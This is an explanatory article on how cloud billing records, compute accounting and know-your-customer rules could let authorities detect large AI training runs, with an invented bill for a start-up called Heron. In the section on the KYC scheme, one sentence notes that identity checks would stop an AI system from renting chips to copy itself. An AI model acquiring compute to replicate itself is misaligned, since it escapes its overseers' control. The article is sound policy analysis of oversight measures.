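# Cloud billing records as a way for authorities to detect large AI training runs

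## Cloud billing records and the ways authorities can obtain them

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power over a network, keep billing records to charge their customers. Each record lists who the customer is, how they pay, which machines they rented, how many, where, for how long and at what price. Most developers of artificial intelligence (AI) find it impractical to build their own data centres, so they rent specialised chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those companies therefore have dated records of how much computing power each developer used.

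Since 2023, researchers and lawmakers, many of them in the United States, have proposed giving governments some of the information in cloud billing records so that they can see who is training the most powerful models. An early proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), took the idea from banking, where banks have to check who their customers are. Cloud providers already bill the developers who rent computing power from them, but some of the biggest developers run their own data centres and may never receive a bill.

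### How rented chips become a bill

A customer opens an account with a provider and supplies a name, an address and a means of payment, such as a credit card or bank account. The customer then orders machines, choosing the model, the number and the region where they are located. Each machine is usually a whole computer with several AI chips. The customer connects over the internet, loads code and data, and starts work, while the provider's software logs when each machine starts and stops. At the end of the billing period, the provider multiplies hours by price and issues an invoice listing each charge and the total.

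Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, defines its billing fields in *Line item details*. A line for ordinary usage includes the account that used the machine, the type of usage, the start and end times, the amount, the rate and the cost. The much simplified bill below is modeled on those fields. It is invented, including the customer, Heron Models, and uses round numbers for prices.

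Account holder: Heron Models Inc. Paying account: 4471. Payment: bank transfer. Billing period: March 2026.

| Account | Item | Place | Start | End | Amount | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4471-research | Machine with 8 AI chips (1,024 machines) | Oregon | 1 March, 00:00 | 1 April, 00:00 | 761,856 machine-hours | $24 | $18,284,544 |
| 4471-product | Machine with 8 AI chips (16 machines) | Virginia | 10 March, 00:00 | 18 March, 08:00 | 3,200 machine-hours | $24 | $76,800 |
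| 4471-research | Storage | Oregon | 1 March, 00:00 | 1 April, 00:00 | 4,000 terabyte-months | $20 | $80,000 |
| 4471-product | Data sent out to the internet | Virginia | 1 March, 00:00 | 1 April, 00:00 | 50 terabytes | $50 | $2,500 |
| Total | | | | | | | $18,443,844 |

The account column matters because one organisation can hold many accounts. AWS's *Column Definitions* has a separate field for the account that pays. Here, two teams at Heron use machines and one account pays the bill, so anyone who wanted to know how much computing power Heron used would have to add up both teams' usage.

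The item column gives the machine model, and therefore the kind of chip. The amount in the first row is 1,024 machines multiplied by the 744 hours in March. Each machine has eight chips, so the row comes to 6,094,848 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip rented for one hour). Start and end times are in universal time. AWS treats the end time as exclusive, so an end time of midnight on 1 April means the machines ran until the end of March. The place is the region where the machines are located, which may be far from the customer. Rate is the price of one unit, and cost is the rate multiplied by the amount.

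A real bill for this customer would have far more lines, because AWS customers can choose to include each machine's identifier in the report. The spending might also be harder to interpret. Customers who commit to machines in advance can pay an upfront fee, which AWS lists on its own line, and the hours they then use can be listed at a rate of zero. Counting hours is safer than counting spending, because an official who ranked customers by what they spent in March could miss a company that had paid in January.

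### Telemetry and content

People often confuse billing records with performance telemetry and customer content, two other kinds of information that a cloud provider holds or could hold. Performance telemetry is the provider's measurements of its own equipment, such as how much power a group of machines draws, how much traffic passes between them, and how busy each chip is. Customer content is whatever the customer puts on the machines, such as code, training data, and the model itself.

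Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give the fullest comparison in *Governing Through the Cloud*, based on interviews with commercial providers and a reading of their privacy policies. They found that providers already collect the machine types and hours used for billing, and judged these records "highly difficult or impossible" for a customer to alter. Identity details are less reliable because a customer can give a false name or address. Providers also collect telemetry about groups of machines to keep the service healthy, and some collect it for each chip. A customer could disguise these measurements by changing how a job runs, though this would probably slow the job down. Providers typically design their services so that they cannot keep or inspect customers' content.

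Of these sources, the bill is the most trustworthy record of how much computing a customer used, but it gives the least information about what the computing was for. The first row of Heron's bill looks like a large training run, but it could be some other job. Telemetry could help with workload classification, which means inferring what kind of job a customer is running without reading the customer's code or data. However, Heim and colleagues warn that analyzing some measurements could expose details of that data.

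Companies make a similar distinction when police ask for records. Microsoft's *Law Enforcement Requests Report* classes credit card and other billing information as "non-content data", separate from what customers create, communicate and store. Amazon's definitions for 2020, as reported in TechHQ's *Amazon shared users' data more than 30,000 times in 2020*, also count information about a customer's use of AWS as non-content. Such data can still be sensitive, because AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret for competitive reasons, and a row like Heron's first one would give a rival a good estimate.

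### Operations, thresholds and the interest in large training runs

These chips perform simple arithmetic operations, often called FLOPs in the literature, each typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers. Training is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and inference is the later use of the finished model to produce answers. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of operations, which for the largest models is around 10^25 or 10^26, a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros. Providers bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim point out that chip-hours can be converted into operations.

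A government would care about this number partly for practical reasons. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare the main ingredients of an AI model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to track, but chips are physical objects that someone can count, and a large training run often needs thousands of them in one data centre, drawing a great deal of power.

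Egan and Heim argue that more computation typically means a more capable model, and that future models might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks or help non-experts design biological weapons. If so, new dangers are likely to appear first in the largest training runs, and a government that can identify the developers can talk to them. Without an outside source, it has to rely on what AI companies choose to report. Egan and Heim also worried about export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but in 2023 a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and American providers had no duty to verify their customers' identities.

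Following this reasoning, lawmakers have set compute thresholds, meaning a number of operations or an amount of chip capacity above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The Illinois count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts the model's behaviour), as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. California's law has applied since January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027. These laws require developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.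 The duties fall on the developer, who also counts the operations, so a cloud provider's bill would give a second count from a separate party.

The thresholds are becoming less reliable. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. Models need less training computation because algorithms have improved. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even the low end would shrink a 10^26 run to roughly 10^25 in about two years. Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more computation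 for inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in one design and only 10^24 in another that reasons longer or samples many answers.

Billing records can still be useful despite these limits. But a reporting rule with a fixed threshold will catch less every year, and lowering the threshold will bring in more customers with ordinary workloads.

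### Four routes from provider to authority

The familiar way to obtain billing records is compelled disclosure, in which an investigator gets a subpoena, court order or warrant about a named customer and the provider hands over that customer's records. Microsoft requires such a demand before it will consider giving law enforcement non-content data. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act governs which kind of demand the investigator needs. TechHQ reported that Amazon processed 523 demands for AWS data in 2020, about three quarters of them from American authorities, and handed over content in only 15 cases. Across all of Amazon's businesses that year, 99.8% of the requests it processed were for non-content data, which includes billing information, according to Fox Business' *Government demands for Amazon customer data rose 800% in 2020*.

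A standing reporting duty requires a provider to file a report, without being asked, whenever a customer meets a trigger set in law, such as exceeding a compute threshold or being foreign. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set out to create such a duty for foreign customers who train highly capable models, but the order is no longer in force. Heim and colleagues think providers should in many cases keep records to themselves until an existing legal power requires disclosure, but they name a large training run as a case where regulators might want proactive reports.

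A provider can also report a customer voluntarily, for example when its staff notice that an account with a false address has just ordered a thousand machines. Providers already exchange information with other companies to prevent fraud, and they could also share it with government, as far as privacy law allows. Voluntary disclosure seems a poor basis for systematic oversight, however, because the customers of most interest are the ones who spend the most, and providers have strong commercial reasons not to upset them.

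Bulk access is the most intrusive of the four methods. The authority obtains the billing records of all customers, or of some large class of them, and searches them itself. These include the bills of animation studios and university laboratories that rent the same chips for graphics or scientific computing. Under a standing report, by contrast, the provider searches everybody's records and the government sees only the few that meet the trigger. Heim and colleagues suggest a much less intrusive option, in which providers would supply aggregated and anonymised usage statistics. A government could use these to track growth in demand for computing power, but not to find out who had trained what.

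### Investigation and monitoring

The choice of route depends on whether authorities are investigating a suspected offence or monitoring lawful activity. An investigation begins with a reason to think that someone has broken the law, and usually with a name, and the billing record helps to confirm or dispel the suspicion. When authorities monitor lawful activity, they have no suspect and are trying to find out which of a great many customers are doing something that is legal but that the government wants to know about.

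Finding large training runs is almost entirely a monitoring problem, because training a large model is not in itself a crime. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require transparency from developers but do not forbid training. Congress has not gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. Prohibitions on training above a given size exist as proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys eight proposals for such agreements, four of which would forbid training above a set number of operations, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27.

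Authorities can therefore use ordinary criminal process to obtain billing records for only a few large runs. A prosecutor could obtain Heron's March bill if Heron had paid with stolen cards or was a front for a company under sanctions. If Heron is just an ambitious start-up, there is no offence to investigate and so no ground for a subpoena, and the prosecutor would probably not have heard of the company. A government that wants to routinely learn of such runs needs a law that requires disclosure, specifies what triggers it and who receives the information, and limits what the recipient may do with it.

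Once a law requires developers to disclose training runs above a threshold, a developer who doesn't report one is breaking the law, and a regulator has a violation to investigate. Heim and colleagues compare this to a selective tax audit. If credible evidence emerges that somebody has trained a sophisticated model without reporting it, the regulator asks the cloud provider to check. The regulator would then use billing records sparingly, one customer at a time. But it would first need evidence from another source, which is hard to count on when a developer keeps its model private.

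## What a cloud bill reveals about an AI training run

A regulator who obtained Heron's March bill would not find a count of operations in it, because providers charge for time. The regulator would have to work out the count from the chip-hours. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting, and its simplest form is one multiplication:

operations = chips × hours × peak speed × utilization

The bill supplies the first two terms. It also lists the machine model, so the regulator can look up the chip's peak speed (the most operations it can perform in an hour) in the manufacturer's specifications. Utilization is the share of peak speed the job achieves. It is often less than half in large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The bill doesn't show utilization, so the regulator has to assume a value, which causes much of the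 method's uncertainty.

### From chip-hours to operations

Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. That is 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour, or 1.42 × 10^18 at 40% utilization, a plausible figure for a well-run training job. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need roughly 29,000 H100s running day and night.

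Heim and colleagues give a higher figure for the same number of operations, around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. That seems too high. By the formula, that run would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and 38,000 chips would be enough for 10^26. The difference hardly affects their argument that very few of a provider's customers have access to so many chips, but it would matter a good deal to a provider deciding whether to report a customer.

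Heron paid $3 per chip-hour, an invented round number that is roughly what H100s have rented for in recent years. At that rate, 70 million chip-hours cost about $210 million, and each $1 change in the rate changes the total by $70 million. A start-up spending that much would be one of its provider's most important customers, but for the largest developers it is a small part of their spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10^26 operations would account for about 2% of that quarter's spending. An official with Anthropic's bills could see immediately that the company was an enormous customer, but would have trouble picking out any particular run.

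### A loose upper bound

An official can avoid guessing at utilization by assuming it is 100%. No job can exceed the chip's peak speed, so the result is an upper bound on the number of operations the customer could have performed. This is most useful for ruling customers out. Anyone who used fewer than 28 million H100-hours cannot have performed 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic.

Unfortunately, the bound depends on the number format. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, because each number takes up half the space. Thresholds set in operations count an 8-bit multiplication the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer who trains in 8-bit can reach the threshold in about 14 million H100-hours instead of 28 million. The gap is wider on newer hardware. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov gives a ratio of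 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips. The customer chooses the number format in software, so the bill doesn't show it.

If Heron's machines contain H100s, the 6.1 million chip-hours on the first row of its March bill could represent any of these totals:

| Number format | Utilization | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 40% | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit | 100% | 2.2 × 10^25 |
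| 8-bit | 100% | 4.3 × 10^25 |

The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations falls inside this range. In 16-bit arithmetic, Heron would cross it at 46% utilization, so if two companies had identical bills, one could exceed the threshold while the other stayed below it because its engineers achieved slightly lower utilization. A second month at the same rate would take the total past 10^25 even on the lowest estimate, provided both months belonged to the same run.

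Outside estimates of real models have the same weakness. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After Anthropic disclosed its lower figures in December 2026, Nesov changed the guess to 16-bit arithmetic and about 25,000 H100s. That meant half as many chips running at half the speed, and so a quarter of the operations. Somebody with the bill would have known the number of chips but would still have had to guess the format.

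One way around the problem is to measure capacity in a unit that accounts for the format. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits. The H100 has nearly the same TPP in either format. The US remote access rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP. But TPP measures how much hardware a customer has, not how much work the hardware did.

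### One bill, many possible jobs

The chip-hours on a cloud bill limit how large a single training run can have been, but they are not evidence that a run of that size took place. Suppose a developer leases 30,000 H100s for a year. That is 263 million chip-hours, enough for 3.7 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilization. The developer could use all of it to train one model, train 37 models with 10^25 operations each, run several hundred experiments with 10^24 each, or train nothing and use the chips to answer its users' questions. The bill would be the same in every case. Heim and colleagues describe the total as a "compute budget" that the customer can divide up in any way.

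How well billed hours reflect actual use also depends on the type of contract. Customers who rent machines on demand pay by the second or the hour, so they have a good reason to switch off idle machines, and their billed hours follow their use fairly closely. Customers who reserve machines for months pay the same even if the chips sit idle, so "hours" in the formula is the length of the contract, and the bill records capacity rather than use. Large developers tend to reserve because they can't count on finding 30,000 spare chips on the day they want them. The method therefore works least well for large developers, the customers a regulator would most like to know about.

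A lease used for experiments may not be harmless, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas for improving a model work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power available for research. In this model, doubling the chips while keeping the same researchers speeds up progress by about 37%. Tadepalli concludes that this favours regulation that restricts computing power for research. If that is right, a developer could stay below every threshold for a single run and still be doing the work that regulators worry about. The total computing power billed would then be a better guide than a count of operations in the final run.

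But the official would first have to subtract the chips that serve users. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by shifting computing power to other uses, and it includes two hypothetical disclosures from a developer. Research to make models more capable takes 66% of the computing power in the first disclosure and 20% in the second, where serving customers takes 51%. A cloud bill could not show the official which case applied.

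Heim and colleagues point out that providers meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster (a group of linked machines), and sometimes charge for it. A model that serves the public has to send its answers out of the cluster, while a training run can go on for weeks with little outside traffic. Heron paid for 50 terabytes of data sent out from Virginia, where it had 16 machines, and for none from Oregon, where it had 1,024. The lack of charges for outgoing data in Oregon, together with the 4,000 terabyte-months of storage there, makes training more likely at that site, but would also fit a physics simulation.

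### What else providers collect

The table below, simplified from Heim and colleagues, lists what billing data, telemetry and customer content could each support. In the last column, "detailed checks" means confirming facts such as which data a developer used for training.

| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | How hard is it to falsify? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, credit card, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Customers can fake much of it | Identity checks |
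| Billing data | Machines requested, hours used | Yes | Very difficult or impossible | Workload classification, compute accounting |
| Measurements of a cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Possible by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed | Workload classification, compute accounting |
| Measurements of each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Possible by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed | Workload classification, compute accounting |
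| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | No rating, since providers typically cannot inspect it | Workload classification, compute accounting, detailed checks |

The data in the third and fourth rows would improve the count of operations. Each chip's built-in counters log how many instructions it has carried out, so a provider that can read them doesn't have to assume a utilization. A provider that can't read them can estimate activity from the traffic between machines or from electricity use. A busy chip draws much more power than an idle one, but power doesn't rise linearly with the work done, so the provider has to calibrate the estimate for each model of chip. Heim and colleagues call these empirical measurements, as opposed to the theoretical estimate from billing data. Even these measurements give an upper bound for any one job, because some of the operations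 may have belonged to other work.

The last row could change. Many recent chips, including the H100, have a protected area that can run code and issue a signed statement about it while keeping the code and data secret. In principle, a developer could use it to prove to a provider or regulator that it had trained on a particular dataset, or stayed under a certain number of operations, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use and that work on applying them to training was at an early stage. The techniques also depend on the developer's cooperation, so they are better for helping an honest company prove its claims than for finding a company that wants to stay unknown.

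### How workload classification works

Very few jobs on a cloud provider's machines use enough chips to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), so the provider can start classifying workloads by ruling out most customers. Billing data is enough to identify the few that remain, who use thousands or tens of thousands of linked chips.

The provider then looks at how the chips behave. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to keep its chips at a fairly constant level of activity and to exchange little data with the internet. The chips would exchange data with each other in regular patterns, because developers split a model across many chips in a few standard ways and the chips have to keep swapping partial results. When a model serves the public, its activity would probably rise and fall with the number of users, and it would send out answers all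 day. Producing text one word at a time also tends to keep a chip's memory busier than its arithmetic units.

According to Heim and colleagues, providers often already use such measurements to understand what customers are running and improve their services. A provider could write rules by hand, such as one that flags steady activity on more than 10,000 chips for a month as probable training. It could also train a machine-learning classifier on labelled examples. Heim and colleagues also suggest asking customers to declare what a large job is for. Software would compare the declaration with the measurements, and staff would follow up if the two didn't match or the software's result was uncertain.

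The best-known accuracy figure comes from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who published measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on this data were 95% accurate. Other researchers have got similar results for scientific computing, in some cases from power draw alone. But the MIT classifiers were telling apart ten designs of AI model, which is a different task from telling training from inference. The researchers had also run most of the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers would use, and nobody was trying to hide what they were running.

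Even a classifier that really was 95% accurate would wrongly flag many customers. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs above a threshold, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. It will catch 19 of the 20, but it will also flag 49 of the other 980, so more than two thirds of the flagged jobs will not be reportable. This is tolerable if a flag leads to a phone call from the provider, but much less so if it leads to a report to the government. Heim and colleagues themselves think a 5% error rate may be too high for that reason.

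More recent proposals would have developers, rather than cloud providers, do the classifying. Dean and Larsen propose that each AI company keep a database of all the computing it uses, in chip-hours, recording each job's purpose, who started it, and which chips, model and data it used. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to mislabel their work. They argue that additional checks could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but nobody has built such a system, and a 6% error could still involve a lot of computing. Six percent of what Anthropic spent in the third quarter would be about $600 million, which at $3 per chip-hour would pay for almost three runs of 10^26 operations.

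Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers tell the public how they allocate their computing power, with outside evaluators embedded in the company to monitor the numbers. A developer knows what its jobs are for, which the bill doesn't show. The cloud provider can supply a total that the developer cannot alter. An auditor with both could at least check that the developer's categories add up to the chip-hours it paid for.

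### Reinforcement learning and training across several sites

A classifier built around the training runs of 2024 would probably do worse today, because developers now put much more work into reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Making the attempts is inference and adjusting the model is training, so a single job mixes the two patterns that the classifier is supposed to separate. The attempts also don't all have to run on one tightly linked cluster. Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably detect large-scale inference and pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), but they didn't claim the same for reinforcement learning.

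Figures from Anthropic suggest how much a provider could miss by looking only for pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on the index against o3's 149. The comparison is rough, because the two companies measure loss on different data and the index scores came from different test set-ups.

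Nobody can tell from these numbers how many chip-hours the reinforcement learning took. Compute accounting is cruder than the classifier, but it would include those hours even if the classifier couldn't identify them, because the customer pays for them like any others.

A training run split across several data centres, as Google's was for the first Gemini Ultra model in 2023, would appear on a cloud bill as separate lines for separate places, with nothing to connect them. Heim and colleagues suggest checking when data moves in and out of each cluster and which machines can communicate, since machines that cannot exchange data are unlikely to be working on the same model. Heavy, regular traffic between two sites would be a good sign of a joint run. However, a classifier built on the assumption that training runs have little outside traffic would count this traffic as evidence against training,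 so a provider whose customers train across sites would have to rewrite its rules.

### Developers with no bill, or with several

Cloud bills don't cover training that a developer does on its own chips. Google designs its own AI chips and trains its Gemini models on them in its own data centres. Meta has built data centres on a similar scale, although it also rents computing power. xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, built a very large data centre in Memphis. These companies presumably keep internal accounts of which team used which machines, but those aren't a supplier's records of a customer, and a law on the sale of cloud services might not cover them. Heim and colleagues included companies that supply computing power to themselves in their definition of a provider, so that a developer couldn't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. However, the provider's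 count of computing use would then come from the same company as the developer's own count, and would lose most of its value as a check.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest examples of frontier developers that rent computing. In 2024, Heim and colleagues listed Microsoft as OpenAI's partner and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Both developers have since signed contracts with more providers and announced large data centres that partners will build for their use. Billing records should therefore exist for most of their training. But a contract for a whole data centre is an extreme form of the flat-rate lease, and its records may show little more than the building's computing capacity and the monthly payment. Several of the biggest Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, run their own data centres, so American providers would have records only of the computing these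 developers rented abroad.

Billing records cover perhaps half of the best-known developers, and those companies are already publicly known. The records are most useful for detecting runs by smaller companies, which are big enough to rent several thousand chips but not to build a data centre. A regulator is much less likely to have heard of these companies, so the bill may be the first sign that one of them has a large run under way.

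Even when a developer rents all its computing, the records can be scattered. Heron's two accounts were easy to add up because they had one payer, but subsidiaries with separate contracts would be harder to connect. If a customer rents from a reseller of a large provider's capacity, the large provider's bill names the reseller, and only the reseller knows who used the machines. A developer may also use several providers for ordinary reasons, such as price or a shortage of chips, and each then holds only part of the total. If one of the providers is in another country, authorities may be unable to get its records.

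Heim and colleagues propose two remedies in general terms. Providers would keep records in a standard form so that an authority could combine them, and would track how fast a customer uses computing power as well as the total. A company that uses 29,000 chips at one provider for a month stands out by its rate, even though it has performed less than a third of 10^26 operations there. Heim and colleagues compare dividing use among providers to splitting a bank deposit to stay under a reporting limit, and expect the temptation to grow as models become more valuable. Combining records would presumably also require somebody to hold many providers' records in one place, which is a larger intrusion than any single provider's report.

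### What Anthropic's figures mean for compute thresholds

Even with perfect measurements, a provider that reported only runs of at least 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Counting reinforcement learning would not have changed this because, according to backslashN, Anthropic's figure already includes it.

The provider could hardly have overlooked Anthropic itself, because the company's total use in a year would be many times 70 million H100-hours even if no single run reached that figure. A reporting duty based on each customer's total use would easily have covered the company, and compute accounting works better for totals than for single runs. But this duty would also cover companies that only run finished models for large numbers of users, and whoever collects the reports would have to distinguish them from companies that train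 models.

backslashN drew a gloomier conclusion about proposals for international agreements. One of them, known as Plan A, would have countries publish improvements in training methods, on the theory that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If frontier models need less computing power than the planners assumed, there are more such clusters, and some may already be outside anyone's view. Nesov was less worried. The statement was about most Claude models, and Nesov thinks that the strongest ones, sold under the names Fable and Mythos, probably took more. Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10^26 operations. If the new methods of 2026 make training about three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to produce its equal. These are an outsider's guesses, but the reasoning is sound: a threshold is useful for as long as the dangerous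 abilities lie above it, and the size of the average new model doesn't settle that.

Lowering the threshold is the obvious response. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100-hours, or 2,900 chips for 100 days, and costs about $21 million at Heron's rate. Many more companies can afford that, including plenty that nobody considers a risk. Anthropic (2026), which favours 10^25, addresses this by proposing a framework that covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That spares small companies the paperwork, but it limits what billing records can add to detection. A company with a billion-dollar research budget is easy to find without them, and an unknown start-up with a $21 million training run would be exempt, even though its cloud provider might be the only one to notice it.

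The European Union sets lower thresholds than most American bills do, and it can designate smaller models directly if they pose a systemic risk, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains. But officials have to know that a model exists before they can designate it.

Thresholds also fail to catch models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. JOLT Digest (2026) notes that this can produce powerful capabilities with a fraction of the operations. The original developer has already paid for the expensive part, perhaps years earlier and with another provider. Before most of the current laws took effect, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raised the related objection that lawmakers had largely assumed better models would come from more pretraining, not from longer reasoning at inference. On a bill, that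 extra reasoning is part of the cost of serving users, spread over the model's life.

Better algorithms will make the problem worse. Even by low estimates, they cut the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days will need only about 360 for the same period in four years. Training it would then cost under $3 million, and its developer's bill would look like a university laboratory's. Faster chips would reduce the chip-hours further.

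That extrapolation is probably too steep at the lower end. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) discusses evidence that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In its made-up example, a new design makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. If most progress is like this, developers with a few hundred chips will benefit less than the headline rate implies, and new abilities will still appear first in large runs. A threshold for billing records would still have to fall over time, but it could fall more slowly.

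## The proposal to make cloud providers identify and report their largest customers

A compute threshold only works if somebody counts each developer's operations and knows who the developer is. In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers do both. Microsoft had called for know-your-customer (KYC) rules for powerful AI earlier that year, but Egan and Heim worked out in some detail how such rules might operate.

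Egan and Heim's proposal was partly meant to close the gap in US export controls that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. A bill introduced in Congress that July would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim opposed a ban because it would drive customers away from American providers and push China towards its own supply. They also thought renting gave the United States more control than selling. A cloud provider can see how many hours a customer has used and cut off access at any time, whereas an exporter can't take back a chip it has shipped.

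The proposal would also be easier to carry out because only a handful of providers own enough chips to train a frontier model, far fewer than there are banks. Heim and colleagues add that each provider typically serves several AI developers, which would simplify a regulator's work.

### How the scheme would work

Egan and Heim would initially set the threshold at roughly the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. Government and industry would review it regularly. It could fall if training became more efficient, or rise if society became better able to cope with powerful AI.

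The provider would keep a running total of each customer's computing use, calculated from billed chip-hours, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either very little computing or a great deal. That was plausible for a threshold set at the frontier, but would be less so for a lower one, which many mid-sized companies might approach.

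The checks resemble those a bank makes on its customers. The provider would collect the company's proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors. It would also collect dates of birth, home addresses and identity numbers for key staff and for owners, defined as anyone who controls the company or holds at least 25% of it. The provider would verify all this against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and record each decision to grant or refuse it. Egan and Heim also wanted proof that a real legal entity was behind each account, so that an AI system could not rent chips to copy itself.

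The duty to report is narrower than the duty to check, because providers would tell the government only about customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim suggest criteria such as a place on a sanctions list, owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, or money from an unclear source. Only one of their criteria, a request for much more computing than the leading models of the day typically need, concerns scale. An American start-up with respectable investors could therefore train a model as large as GPT-4 without the provider reporting it. This fits badly with another of their aims, to point officials towards the companies at the cutting edge. To achieve that, the government would have to define the profile broadly or ask providers for those companies' names.

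Providers would also have to notice when one customer was posing as several. This is feasible within a single provider but harder across several, because American antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim wanted official guidance on this. They also pointed to private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

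A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, with powers to fine providers and order them to stop serving a customer. Egan and Heim admit that the unit might struggle to tell whether a provider was meeting its obligations, since the provider would understand the technology much better. They suggest spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers.

### Heron under the scheme

Suppose that Heron, the invented start-up from the March bill, rents its 8,192 H100 chips in Oregon month by month. The threshold is 2 × 10^25 operations, the estimate for GPT-4 that Sastry and colleagues use. If the provider assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, Heron performs about 2.8 × 10^23 operations a day. The first warning comes on 5 April and the second on 27 April, and Heron reaches the threshold on 11 May. If the provider assumes 100% utilization, Heron reaches it on 29 March, so the rules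 would have to specify which utilization figure to use.

The running total covers everything Heron does with the chips, including failed experiments. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the training run itself, so a customer could cross the threshold well before any single run did. The total also needs a time limit. Without one, a company that steadily rented 300 H100s for ordinary work would cross the threshold in a little over five years.

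In practice the provider would probably start its checks much earlier. Egan and Heim point out that nobody buys tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing without talking to the sales staff, who already want to know whether the customer can pay.

Suppose the provider finds that a foreign holding company owns 30% of a customer, Heron. The provider must identify the person behind the holding company. If Heron won't explain where the money came from, the provider reports Heron to the government, and Heron may lose access to its chips. If the investor turns out to be a retired software executive with nothing to hide, the provider keeps the paperwork on file and does not report Heron to the government.

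### Four roles for a provider

In March 2024 Heim, Egan and colleagues widened the proposal. They describe four roles for cloud providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Airlines already do something similar when they maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

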